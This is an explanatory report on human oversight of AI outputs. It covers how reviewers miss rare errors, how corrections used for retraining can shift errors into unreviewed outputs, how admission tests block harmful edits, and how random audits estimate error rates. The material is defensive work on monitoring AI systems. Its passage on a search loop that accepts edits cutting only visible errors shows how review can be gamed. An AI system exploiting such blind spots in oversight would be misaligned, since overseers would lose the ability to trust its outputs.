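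Planted errors can improve review as well as measure it. In many countries, airport X-ray machines insert images of guns or explosives into scans of passengers' bags and tell screeners immediately when they spot one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the 250 real searches. When the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, most of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the real searches, and false alarms stayed rare.

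A later experiment used two targets, T and O, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra searches. Planted dosing errors may therefore do little to help a pharmacist notice a missing warning. The added workload is also a problem. One planted case for every five real ones would give the hospital's clinicians 400 extra drafts a week, which would take about 13 hours to read. Ten a week are enough to measure the catch rate but would probably be too few to raise it.

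Other remedies for rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

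Reviewers can **record their own answer before they see the AI's**, so that the AI's can't influence it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and it leaves a record of where person and machine disagreed. However, a reviewer who does the whole task first saves no time. A quicker version asks for only one crucial judgement. For example, a clinician could read the patient's message and note whether it needs urgent attention before opening the draft reply. At one minute per message, this would add 33 hours to the hospital's 67 hours of weekly review. It addresses the kind of mistake that 15 of 20 physicians made with the child's ketoacidosis, though nobody in that simulation tried it.

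**Limits on pace.** A minimum time per case is worth having because it stops managers from scheduling reviews too quickly for anyone to do them properly. But an organisation shouldn't count on it to raise the catch rate, because it doesn't make reviewers look harder. Becker and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before answering failed to eliminate the rare-target effect, although Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a delay made people less reluctant to report a target.

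**A second reader.** The evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher reduces the rare-target effect. A second reader helps less when both readers tend to miss the same errors. Showing both the same AI answer can easily cause this, so the second reader should ideally see neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI.

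**AI-written critiques.** A second AI system can list possible faults in an output for the reviewer to check. This seems to work best when it points to something the reviewer can verify quickly, as software does when it marks a spot during a colonoscopy. In the Google DeepMind study, raters benefited from seeing the evidence the AI had found, at least at first, but not from seeing its reasoning and verdict. A critique should therefore quote the passage in the record that contradicts the draft and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Even a good critique may lead reviewers to look less carefully at whatever it doesn't mention, as the eye-tracking study illustrates.

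**Training and practice.** Courses on the limits of AI aren't enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong suggestions still misled physicians, though all 44 had completed 20 hours of such training. With no untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the training helped. Regular work without AI is a more direct response to the Polish findings, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. Whether it preserves skill, and how much of it people need, is still uncertain. But it lets the organisation compare each team's results with and without AI and notice a decline.

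### Whether oversight rules can do harm

These remedies cost money, and an organisation can satisfy a weak oversight rule without any of them. Ben Green, whose work Mitchell and colleagues cite, argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 8% of claims, and the officials who must approve each refusal catch a quarter of the mistakes, so the agency still wrongly refuses 6%. Review of this kind, which Spatola calls "procedural theater", lets the agency tell a court or a newspaper that a person made every decision, when it might otherwise have had to fix the software or give it up. The official who signed the refusal may also take the blame.

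Mitchell and colleagues are less pessimistic, since they propose more than a dozen ways to support human overseers. They criticise developers and employers for leaving reviewers to cope alone. They also reject the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but some of their evidence for lasting mental effects comes from users' own accounts and early measurements of brain activity. Their paper is also about agents, whose work is harder to follow than a single draft or recommendation.

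People who think oversight can work mostly treat it as a matter of design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. People would approve individual decisions that involve a lot of money or a vulnerable group, monitor the rest for exceptions, and review overall results. Each method has a known weakness: approval turns into rubber-stamping, attention fades during monitoring, and overall results reveal harm to individuals late. Combining the methods is meant to compensate for these weaknesses. Some direct evidence also supports review, including the large drop in errors in speech-recognition notes and a Swedish mammography trial in which radiologists working with AI found more cancers.

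Both sides could accept a test based on the catch rate. Green's objection is strongest where an agency treats an official's signature as a safeguard without knowing how many errors the official catches. If the benefits agency had to plant errors and publish the share its officials caught, it couldn't present a 25% catch rate as a safeguard for long. It would have to give officials more time and better evidence, or stop using the software for refusals.

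## Using reviewers' corrections to improve the model or the threshold

A reviewer's correction fixes one output, and the organisation can also use it to prevent similar errors. To do that, it needs to record more than the corrected output and to know what the unreviewed outputs are like.

### What a correction should record

Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital changes a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg. If the hospital stores only the final dose, nobody can later tell whether the software failed to account for the patient's weak kidneys or the pharmacy had run out of 10 mg tablets. The hospital should use the correction to improve the software only if the software missed the kidney problem.

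| What to record | In this example | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| The case and the AI's original output | Patient's file, 10 mg | Someone can reproduce the error |
| The change | 5 mg | It supplies the right answer for training |
| The reason | Weak kidneys | It separates errors from preferences and stock problems |
| The reviewer | Pharmacist 14 | Someone can trace and settle disagreements |
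| Whether the reviewer saw the AI's answer first | Yes | Agreement is weaker evidence if the reviewer saw it |
| Why the case went to a reviewer | All dose advice does | It separates random picks from low-scoring cases |
| The model version and the policy in force | Version 3, January policy | It shows when the correction is out of date |

Approvals need the same record, because a reviewer who saw the AI's answer may simply have followed it.

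*WeVisOne-VL* (2026), about an image-recognition model, describes a similar practice. Each release of the training data records where the labels came from, which model version exposed each error, and how reviewers revised the label. When the model's output differs from a label, a person investigates, and the label changes only if it is wrong.

Asking for more detail can discourage people from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who had to supply the right label whenever they rejected an AI suggestion made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also made fewer needless changes, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering specific alternatives where possible and letting people revise mistaken corrections. A short list of reasons with an optional text box is probably enough for most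 reviews.

### Five uses of a correction

If the threshold stays fixed, the share of outputs sent to review falls only when more outputs score above it. Where a rule sends every output to a person, as with the hospital's dose advice, improving the model does not lower that share unless someone also changes the rule.

To retrain the model, the organisation checks a batch of corrections, adds them to the training data, trains a new version, and releases it if it does better than the old one. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that sorts comments from users of SAP's business software. Two people keep correcting its labels, and the team retrains it in batches on a collection that has reached 8,757 comments. Retraining can reduce review safely only if the new version gives higher confidence scores to outputs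 it gets right. If scores also rise for outputs it gets wrong, fewer outputs go to reviewers and more errors go uncorrected.

An organisation that can't retrain its supplier's model can edit the prompt or the rules around it. For example, if reviewers keep correcting outputs that overlook kidney function, the organisation can add an instruction to check the latest test result. The new instruction applies immediately to every case, including any it makes worse. After any prompt change, the organisation has to set the threshold again before it relies on reviewing a smaller share of cases.

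The system can also store corrected cases, search them for similar ones when a new case arrives, and add those to the model's prompt. This works only if similar cases recur and the search finds the right ones. According to Northeastern University's post on invoices, the closest match isn't always a good guide, because a past invoice from the same vendor may be little help in deciding which account or property a new one belongs to. The share of outputs sent to review falls if those with a good precedent also get higher scores.

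Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy without changing the outputs, and this can increase review. In the earlier calibration table, the 600 outputs in the top group had an average score of 0.98, but only 94% were right. If the organisation rescored the group at 0.94, all 600 would fall below a threshold of 0.95 and go to a reviewer. Recalibration reduces review only where the original scores were too low.

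Lowering the threshold directly reduces the review share, and corrections can provide evidence that doing so is acceptable. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and reviewers have checked 1,000 outputs scored between 0.90 and 0.95 and corrected eight. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, about ten of those outputs were wrong, or 1%. An organisation that can tolerate this error rate could lower the threshold to 0.90 and release such outputs without review. But it would then get no more corrections from them, so it wouldn't notice if their error rate rose. Corrections to outputs below the threshold also don't show whether outputs above it are safe.

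### What reviewers never see

Ordinary corrections come only from outputs that somebody chose to review. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them, and judges don't release people at random. The records of released defendants therefore can't simply be used to predict how jailed defendants would have behaved.

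D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a small-loans company he advised. Where a model was stricter than the loan officers, he could check its decisions against borrowers' repayments. He could not do this where the model would have lent and the officer had refused, because there was no loan to repay.

The organisation with 10,000 outputs a week has the same problem. Suppose it retrains its model on corrections from the 3,000 reviewed outputs and then processes another 10,000, with the same review share and catch rate. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the running example.)

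| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 3,000 reviewed outputs | 300 | 150 |
| Errors among the 7,000 unreviewed outputs | 100 | 210 |
| All errors | 400 | 360 |
| Errors caught, at an 80% catch rate | 240 | 120 |
| Errors missed by reviewers | 60 | 30 |
| Errors escaped | 160 | 240 |

The model has improved overall, making 360 errors instead of 400, but the errors that escape review have risen from 160 to 240 because most of the remaining errors are in outputs that nobody reviews. The reviewers' report lists only the errors they caught, which fell from 240 to 120, so errors seem to have halved.

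Such a shift could happen in a system that assigns invoices to accounts if reviewers keep moving low-confidence builders' invoices from "repairs" to "improvements". The retrained model might then assign builders' invoices in general to "improvements", including plain repairs that it used to code correctly with high confidence. It would still have high confidence in these wrong assignments.

A manager who trusts the report might then halve the amount of review. If the 1,500 outputs still under review contained 100 of the 150 errors, the number reviewers catch would fall again, to 80, while the number of uncaught errors would rise to 280.

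*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on selected cases can move a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if the population never changes. In the paper's example, put in terms of loans, nine in ten applicants belong to group A, one in ten belongs to group B, and all of them would repay. The model starts with a slight preference for group B and lends only to that group. Retraining on group B's results alone pushes the preference to its maximum, whereas retraining on everyone's results would have removed it.

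*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard methods for adjusting biased samples often fail with selective labels. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model for the worst case consistent with what the organisation knows about the unlabelled cases. In a lending simulation, this did almost as well as training with every label. However, the method's guarantee is weak when little is known about the unlabelled cases.

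This problem is easier to fix for people who review AI outputs than for judges. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but an expert can still check an output that went out unreviewed. Checking a random sample of the 7,000 unreviewed outputs could therefore reveal the rise.

Another difficulty arises when staff act on a prediction and change the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will have to return to hospital, a nurse arranges extra care, and the patient stays well. Retraining on this result could lower the model's risk estimates for such patients, so the next version might not alert the nurse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated updating of this kind can worsen performance even if the methods for fitting the model improve. The hospital therefore has to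 record what staff did in response to an output as well as what happened afterwards.

### When the labels are wrong

In the week before retraining, reviewers approved 2,760 outputs, of which 60 were wrong. If the organisation uses these approvals as training labels and treats the 7,000 unreviewed outputs as correct, its training data will include corrections for 240 of the model's errors but label the other 160 as correct. Training would then reinforce those 160 errors, which are 40% of the total. A later version that repeated those errors would still score well on any test built from the same labels.

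*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) warns that comparing a model with human decisions can mislead when those decisions may be wrong. It recommends having outside experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients and, at a minimum, training only on decisions known with enough confidence to be correct. By that standard, the training data should exclude an approval that took four seconds.

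Unexamined approvals are in effect the model's own labels, and training on those can increase its bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly trained an image classifier on data that included its own labels. Its bias towards the label "dog" grew by 0.8% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and by 0.3% when it supplied half. Average accuracy improved in both cases because the training set was also growing, so an accuracy figure alone would have hidden the bias.

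People can also reinforce a model's mistakes while labelling. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) raises this concern about systems that update their suggestions from each person's answers. Someone who accepts wrong suggestions may get more of them.

Reviewers' tendency to miss rare errors can also carry over into the model. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label images and get feedback on some that have known answers. When the feedback images contained a balance of positive and negative cases, people missed fewer of the rare positives among the other images but raised more false alarms. Image classifiers trained on statistically recalibrated labels were better at detecting rare cases.

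Software can find some bad labels before training. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks labelling work against written instructions as people do it. Over a month, workers accepted and fixed 82% of the errors it flagged and dismissed the rest as false alarms. The figure doesn't show how many errors the system missed, and changes to the interface may have contributed to it. In a separate test on artificial conversations, the system was perfect on formatting rules, but only 40% of its warnings about subjective rules, such as keeping a professional tone, were right.

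Experts disagree about such rules as well. If one doctor softens the wording of draft replies and another makes it blunter, the retrained model will tend to follow whoever reviewed more drafts. The hospital should settle the disagreement before either set of changes becomes training data. *WeVisOne-VL* sensibly excludes unresolved cases from training, but the model then learns nothing about the hardest cases, so people should keep reviewing them.

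Northeastern University's post says that a system that learns too quickly from corrections may copy a person's mistake, while one that learns too slowly makes people correct the same error repeatedly. One compromise is to apply a correction immediately to the same customer's next matching invoice, but wait for several people to agree before changing the model for everyone.

Corrections can also become outdated when the policy behind them changes. Suppose the hospital's health plan used to require six weeks of physiotherapy before paying for a back scan, and dropped the requirement in June. Doctors' corrections from May would still teach the model to refuse scans for patients who hadn't done the physiotherapy. The plan has to find such corrections and either remove them or relabel them under the new policy. It can do this only if each correction has a date or a policy version.

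### Testing a fix before release

Updating a model with accurate corrections can still make it fail some cases it used to get right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. If an update fixes 300 of 10,000 outputs and breaks 200, total errors fall by 100, but 200 people now get wrong answers because of the update. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) argues that such losses may outweigh the gains, because people have learned when they can trust the old version.

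Negative flips, the cases an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, may escape review because they can include cases the old model answered with high confidence (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs of these flips in language models and found none that works universally. The organisation therefore needs a regression test, which runs both versions on a fixed set of cases with known answers and counts the cases that only the new version gets wrong. *WeVisOne-VL* keeps such a set out of both training and threshold setting. The set also has to be large, because even if the new version makes no errors on 600 cases the old one got right, the true rate of negative flips could still be as high as 0.5%.

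Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tests this kind of safeguard in a simulated credit pipeline. One step checks the owners of companies against official lists and bad press, and either flags or clears each case. The rule for flagging then changes, for example by raising the ownership stake that counts, and the software starts to flag too many cases. A search program proposes edits to the software, and an admission test checks each edit on past cases. An edit passes if it meets two conditions:

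1. It reduces the kind of error that prompted it by more than chance is likely to explain.
2. It turns no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones.

In one run, the program proposed ignoring whether an owner appeared on an official list. This would have removed 287 false positives (needless flags) and added only four. But it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong by clearing listed owners with large stakes, so it failed the test. The program later proposed calculating each owner's stake through the whole chain of companies. That change cut the false-positive rate by 26.3 percentage points, made only 21 correct answers (0.31%) wrong, and passed the test.

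The simulated analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they saw nearly all the needless flags and few of the missed cases. Akhtyamov also ran the loop without the admission test, accepting any edit that reduced the errors visible to the analysts. Over 90 runs, the loop accepted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 runs, the final software cleared more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of ten runs, it cleared an average of 79.7% of such cases, while its false-positive rate was as low as that of the correct software.

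With the test in place, the loop accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of those 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov acknowledges that this is a weak check, because the separate cases came from the same data and the same rule as the cases used in the test. The comparison with the loop run without the test is more informative.

The admission test also depends on current labels. When past cases kept their labels from before the rule change, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct fix. Akhtyamov proposes that compliance staff write the new rule as code and use it to relabel the past cases, though a mistake in that code would lead the software to follow the wrong rule. Even with current labels, the test rejected the right fix in half the runs of the hardest setting. Raising the limit on broken cases from 0.5% to 1%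 solved this without admitting a harmful edit.

All these results come from simulations. The cases were artificial, a fixed rule with random errors stood in for the AI agent, and the search program chose from a list of edits that included the right one. The study shows how an admission test can stop a loop that learns only from visible errors, but it doesn't show whether a language model would propose good fixes.

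### Learning from feedback without retraining

Human feedback can adjust a threshold without changing the model. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) does this for inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, such as when a model that recognises healthy brains and Alzheimer's disease receives a scan showing some other illness. A false positive here is an unfamiliar input that the system accepts as familiar and lets the model classify. Conventional thresholds accepted between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar inputs on a standard benchmark.

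The method starts by sending every input to an expert, who says whether it is familiar. The system uses these answers to estimate the false-positive rate at every threshold, and adds a safety margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. It then uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, such as 5%. It also sends experts a random share of the inputs it accepts, so that it keeps getting answers from both sides of the threshold.

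How long full review lasts depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. The last column below multiplies the first two.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Average number of inputs before the threshold can move | Unfamiliar inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |

In these simulations, the system needed about 350 unfamiliar inputs before experts could safely stop reviewing everything. This took longer when the problem was rarer. At the hospital's 2,000 draft replies a week, 14,167 inputs would take seven weeks. The system also sent experts 20% of the inputs it accepted, so they always reviewed at least 20% of all inputs on average.

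The proof assumes that the kinds of unfamiliar input stay the same, and it holds with a probability the operator chooses. The experiments used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires, because the proven margin can be too cautious in practice. When the researchers changed the unfamiliar inputs halfway through, the false-positive rate rose above 5% until the system adapted. A stricter version returns to full review as soon as it detects a change, so the review load can rise as well as fall. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), adapts the scoring method as well as the threshold.

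In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) instead change what the system has stored. Their detector looks for defects in photographs of products. It stores a memory of how small patches of a normal product look, and flags a photograph if any patch differs too much from everything in the memory. When an inspector marks a flagged product as normal, the system adds patches from that photograph to the memory, and the correction takes effect immediately.

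When a detector started with only ten photographs of normal products, reviewers' corrections closed a median 66% of the gap between it and a detector with the full training set. Performance improved significantly in 12 of 15 product categories and got significantly worse in none. The gains were smaller for detectors that already had the full set. In several categories, performance on the reviewed photographs kept improving while performance on photographs held back for testing got worse. Adding only image patches that differed enough from those already in the detector's memory prevented this in all but one category.

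Correcting needless flags gave encouraging results, but correcting missed defects had almost no effect. Inspectors might therefore have fewer good products to check while still letting through about as many bad ones. The experiment also used the known answers to simulate inspectors' feedback, so it doesn't show what happens when inspectors make mistakes.

### When feedback does lower the load

Reviewers' corrections are most likely to reduce the need for review when the task is stable, the right answer is available quickly and reliably, and the same errors recur. Invoice coding often meets these conditions, because the same suppliers send similar bills every month and an accountant who knows the customer's rules can usually tell at once which account is right. Document review in litigation is similar in some ways, since lawyers' decisions can train software to sort the rest of a fixed collection.

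Suppose 200 of the organisation's 3,000 weekly reviews are invoices from one supplier, and reviewers make the same change to all of them. Once the error is fixed and the system gives these invoices high scores that are justified, they can go out unreviewed. At five minutes each, that saves about 17 hours a week. If the 200 corrections had 200 unrelated causes, fixing one would save five minutes at most.

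In a Northeastern University post, an author who works with a vendor argues for daily retraining, which he says lets the software learn from accountants without extra effort on their part. He also suggests using weaker signals, such as how long an accountant spends on a field, to identify difficult cases. This could plausibly work for recurring invoices, but the post gives no figures for how much the share of cases reviewed has fallen or how many wrong entries get through.

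Reductions in human review are also likely to slow, because an organisation will usually fix the most frequent errors first. That leaves many rare errors, each with few corrections to learn from. Refusals of health cover pose this problem from the start, because patients differ, competent doctors disagree, and it may take months to find out whether a refusal did harm.

Using corrections also takes time, which reduces the saving. If an expert spends ten hours a week settling disagreements, removing outdated corrections and running regression tests, the 17 hours saved on that supplier's invoices fall to seven.

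## Auditing the outputs that nobody reviews

When the organisation in the running example retrained its model, errors among the 7,000 outputs it released without review rose from 100 to 210 a week, while the reviewers' figures improved. (These numbers are invented.) Checking some of those 7,000 outputs could have revealed the rise, but only if it chose them in the right way.

### Why the sample has to be random

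Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong, such as those that scored just above the threshold, can misstate the overall error rate and miss new errors elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 have such scores and 40 of them are wrong, while the other 6,000 contain 60 errors. Checking only the 1,000 would suggest an error rate of 4%, when the true rate across all 7,000 is 1.4%. If the retrained model then made 170 errors among the other 6,000, the check would still show 4%, because it doesn't cover those outputs.

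To estimate the error rate among released outputs, an organisation has to give each one a known chance of being audited. The simplest way is to give them all the same chance, whatever their confidence scores.

Medical laboratories face this choice when they check their own work on cervical smears. A specialist called a cytotechnologist examines each slide for abnormal cells. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that targeted checks of negative slides help find problem areas, such as a particular staff member. But only random rescreening can give a laboratory's false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides that it reports as negative.

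The share of negative results found to be doubtful or wrong can vary widely with which ones are rechecked. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists results from one state laboratory, where a second look found abnormal or doubtful cells in 0.7% of a random sample of negative slides, 1.5% of negative slides from a high-risk group of patients, and 13.6% of negative slides from the five years before a patient's smear showed a high-grade lesion or cancer.

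Slides from women who later became ill are still worth checking. The New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Cytopathology Standards* (2016) describes a federal rule that laboratories must review a patient's slides from the previous five years when they find a high-grade lesion or cancer. If they find a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, they must notify her doctor. A hospital could likewise review earlier AI outputs whenever a patient comes to harm, but it would learn about causes rather than the overall error rate.

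### How to run the audit

1. Draw outputs at random from everything the system released without review.
2. Hide the AI's confidence score from the auditor and, where possible, the AI's answer.
3. Have someone qualified to judge that kind of output decide each case afresh from the original material.
4. Compare the auditor's answer with the AI's, and put right any error that can still be put right.
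5. Calculate the error rate, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.
6. Break the results down by domain and by the groups of people affected.

Hiding the AI's answer from the auditor is easy when the output is a label or a dose. When the output is a letter, the auditor can note what a correct letter would need to contain before reading it.

Auditors may also guess what they are expected to find. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, describe a Polish audit of 374 slides that laboratories had reported as negative in the 42 months before a cancer diagnosis. The audit also included 866 randomly drawn slides so that the three auditors couldn't assume every slide was a missed cancer. At least two auditors found abnormal cells in 54.6% of the 374 slides.

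The three auditors were all professors with over 30 years' experience, yet any two of them agreed on only 37% to 62% of the random slides. At least two of the three found abnormalities in 24% of the random slides that laboratories had called normal, although laboratories in this programme reported abnormalities in only 2.6% of all smears. The laboratories may have missed many abnormalities, but auditors who knew the subject of the study may also have been too ready to find them.

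False alarms distort an audit most when errors are rare. If 0.1% of outputs are wrong, and auditors reject all of those plus 1% of the correct ones, they will measure an error rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A second auditor should therefore confirm each apparent error, which takes little time because there are few of them.

### What a clean sample shows

Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

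(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. After 250 cases without an error, the length of one stage in a Utah pilot programme, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If the sample contains one error, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the organisation needs about 4,700 cases to show the same thing.

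Even a good system can fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, there is a 78% chance that 3,000 cases will include at least one error. An organisation should therefore plan to audit more than the minimum number of cases.

Results for small groups take much longer to become useful. In a weekly sample of 350, a group that accounts for 5% of outputs contributes about 18 cases. If all 18 are right, the group's error rate could still be as high as 17%. After a year without an error in that group, that upper bound would fall to about 0.3%.

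The rule assumes that the draws are random and that auditors miss nothing. If they catch only half the errors, the bound doubles, and 250 clean cases allow an error rate of up to 2.4%:

Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (number of cases × auditors' catch rate)

Auditors can miss most of the errors they are checking for. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which rescreening caught only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first screening had missed at the lowest threshold for abnormality, and none at higher thresholds. Most US laboratories that measure themselves by rescreening report finding well over 95% of abnormal slides, whereas large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%.

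If auditors catch 30% of errors and find none in 250 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 4%. An organisation can measure its auditors' catch rate by planting known errors in the audit sample. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, reports that at least two laboratories tested their checks this way, using slides they knew to be abnormal.

Renshaw and colleagues measured it differently, by having a colleague of the examiner take a quick look at each of 51,792 smears before the full examination. The researchers then counted how many of the abnormal slides found in the full examination had been missed in the quick look, and used this to correct their estimate. For an audit of AI outputs, the equivalent correction is to divide the number of errors the auditors find by the fraction of errors they catch.

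They also tested whether a laboratory could skip this work and judge its staff by how often they reported something abnormal. This rate was a good guide to performance when the laboratory found 85% of abnormal slides (correlation 0.83). The correlation disappeared in a group of staff selected so that together they found 95%. The rate may therefore be of little use to managers once performance is good.

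### One week's evidence and four weeks'

Suppose the organisation audits 5% of its 7,000 unreviewed outputs each week, or 350, and its auditors catch every error. Before retraining, 1.4% of these outputs were wrong, and afterwards 3% were.

| | 1.4% wrong | 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected in one week (350 cases) | 5 | 10 or 11 |
| 95% interval from one week | 0.5% to 3.3% | 1.4% to 5.2% (for 10 errors) |
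| Errors expected in four weeks (1,400 cases) | 20 | 42 |
| 95% interval from four weeks | 0.9% to 2.2% | 2.2% to 4.0% |

One week of results is weak evidence because the intervals overlap so much. If the organisation investigated whenever it found eight or more errors, it would raise a false alarm in about 13% of weeks at the old rate and miss the increase in about 17% of weeks at the new rate. With four weeks of results and a threshold of 30 errors, the chance of each mistake falls to about 2%.

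But waiting four weeks does harm, because at the higher rate 840 wrong outputs would go out unreviewed in that time, 440 more than before. After a bad week, the organisation could instead draw another 1,050 outputs from the same week and have its answer within days.

At five minutes per case, the regular audit takes 29 hours a week and the extra one takes another 88. The regular audit adds about 12% to the 250 hours that reviewers already work and raises the share of cases reviewed from 30% to 33.5%. The actual hours are probably higher, since judging a case afresh usually takes longer than checking an answer.

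### Checking more of the risky outputs

A plain random sample may include very few of the outputs that worry an organisation most. The organisation can check a larger share of those, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose 700 of the 7,000 unreviewed outputs are of a risky kind. Auditors could check one in five of these and one in 30 of the rest, and the audit would still cover 350 cases.

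| | Risky | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed outputs | 700 | 6,300 | 7,000 |
| Outputs checked | 140 | 210 | 350 |
| Errors found | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Outputs each checked case stands for | 5 | 30 | |
| Estimated errors | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The estimated error rate is 1.4%, or 100 errors in 7,000 outputs. This estimate weights each of the 10 errors found by the number of outputs that its case stands for, because risky outputs make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of all unreviewed outputs. Dividing the 10 errors by the 350 sampled cases without weighting gives 2.9%, which wrongly suggests an error rate like that of the bad weeks after retraining.

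In this example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a plain sample of 350. The advantage is that auditors check 140 risky outputs instead of about 35. However, each error found in a routine output adds 30 to the estimate, so a single mistake by an auditor on those outputs can change the result substantially.

*Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a laboratory that rescreened all the negative smears from clinics and other sources where more than 20% of results were positive, and 5% of the negative smears from the rest. It found a false-negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% when it rescreened a random 10% of all negative smears. Targeting found errors more efficiently, but the 5.9% applies to the chosen slides and would need weighting to give an estimate for the whole laboratory.

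Weighting doesn't correct for auditors' mistakes, but those mistakes matter less when the aim is to compare two systems. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, compared methods of document review and found that a fair comparison requires a properly designed random sample and assessors who judge it independently, even if they sometimes make mistakes.

### Labels the model would otherwise lack

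An audit also produces training data. It eases the problem of selective labels by adding 350 labelled cases a week from outputs that scored above the threshold, including errors the model made with high confidence. Each case in the 5% sample represents 20 unreviewed outputs, so it should count 20 times as much in training as a case that reviewers would have seen anyway.

The organisation can also use these labels to help recalibrate high scores, or to test a new model version on cases the old one got right. It should keep these test cases out of training. Learning from the errors will be slow, because an audit that finds five a week yields only about 260 a year.

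### The 10% rule for cervical smears

The New York State Department of Health requires laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the smears that each cytotechnologist reads as negative, a standard it revised to match federal regulation. Laboratories draw the slides at random from the whole caseload but must include some from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer. Laboratories that employ only pathologists are exempt but need another programme to detect errors. According to PathologyOutlines, the College of American Pathologists' checklist includes the same 10% minimum.

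The rule therefore helps laboratories both find missed lesions and measure quality. A laboratory that adds high-risk slides has to record how it chose them, or it can't weight the results. The rule also protects only some patients directly, because a random 10% of slides will contain only about a tenth of the missed lesions.

Rescreening results can look better or worse depending on which rate a laboratory reports. In an example from CDC, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides in 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 turns up five more. About 99.5% of its negative reports were right, but it missed five of the 25 abnormal slides, or 20%. CDC suggests that a miss rate above 20% may need investigation and puts the lowest achievable rate for manual screening at about 5%. An organisation that audits AI outputs should likewise report the share of all errors that its process misses, because that share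 can be high even when 99% of the outputs it passes are correct.

UK laboratories took another approach. *Technological advances* reports that experts recommended a 60-second look at every negative or inadequate slide instead of a full check of 10%, because it was as sensitive in preventing false negatives. When the Welsh programme began in 1999, all its laboratories and 96% of those in England used some version of this rapid review. A quick look at every AI output could make sense where serious errors are easy to spot, but it would be a poor way to find an omission in a long medical file.

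### The elusion test in litigation

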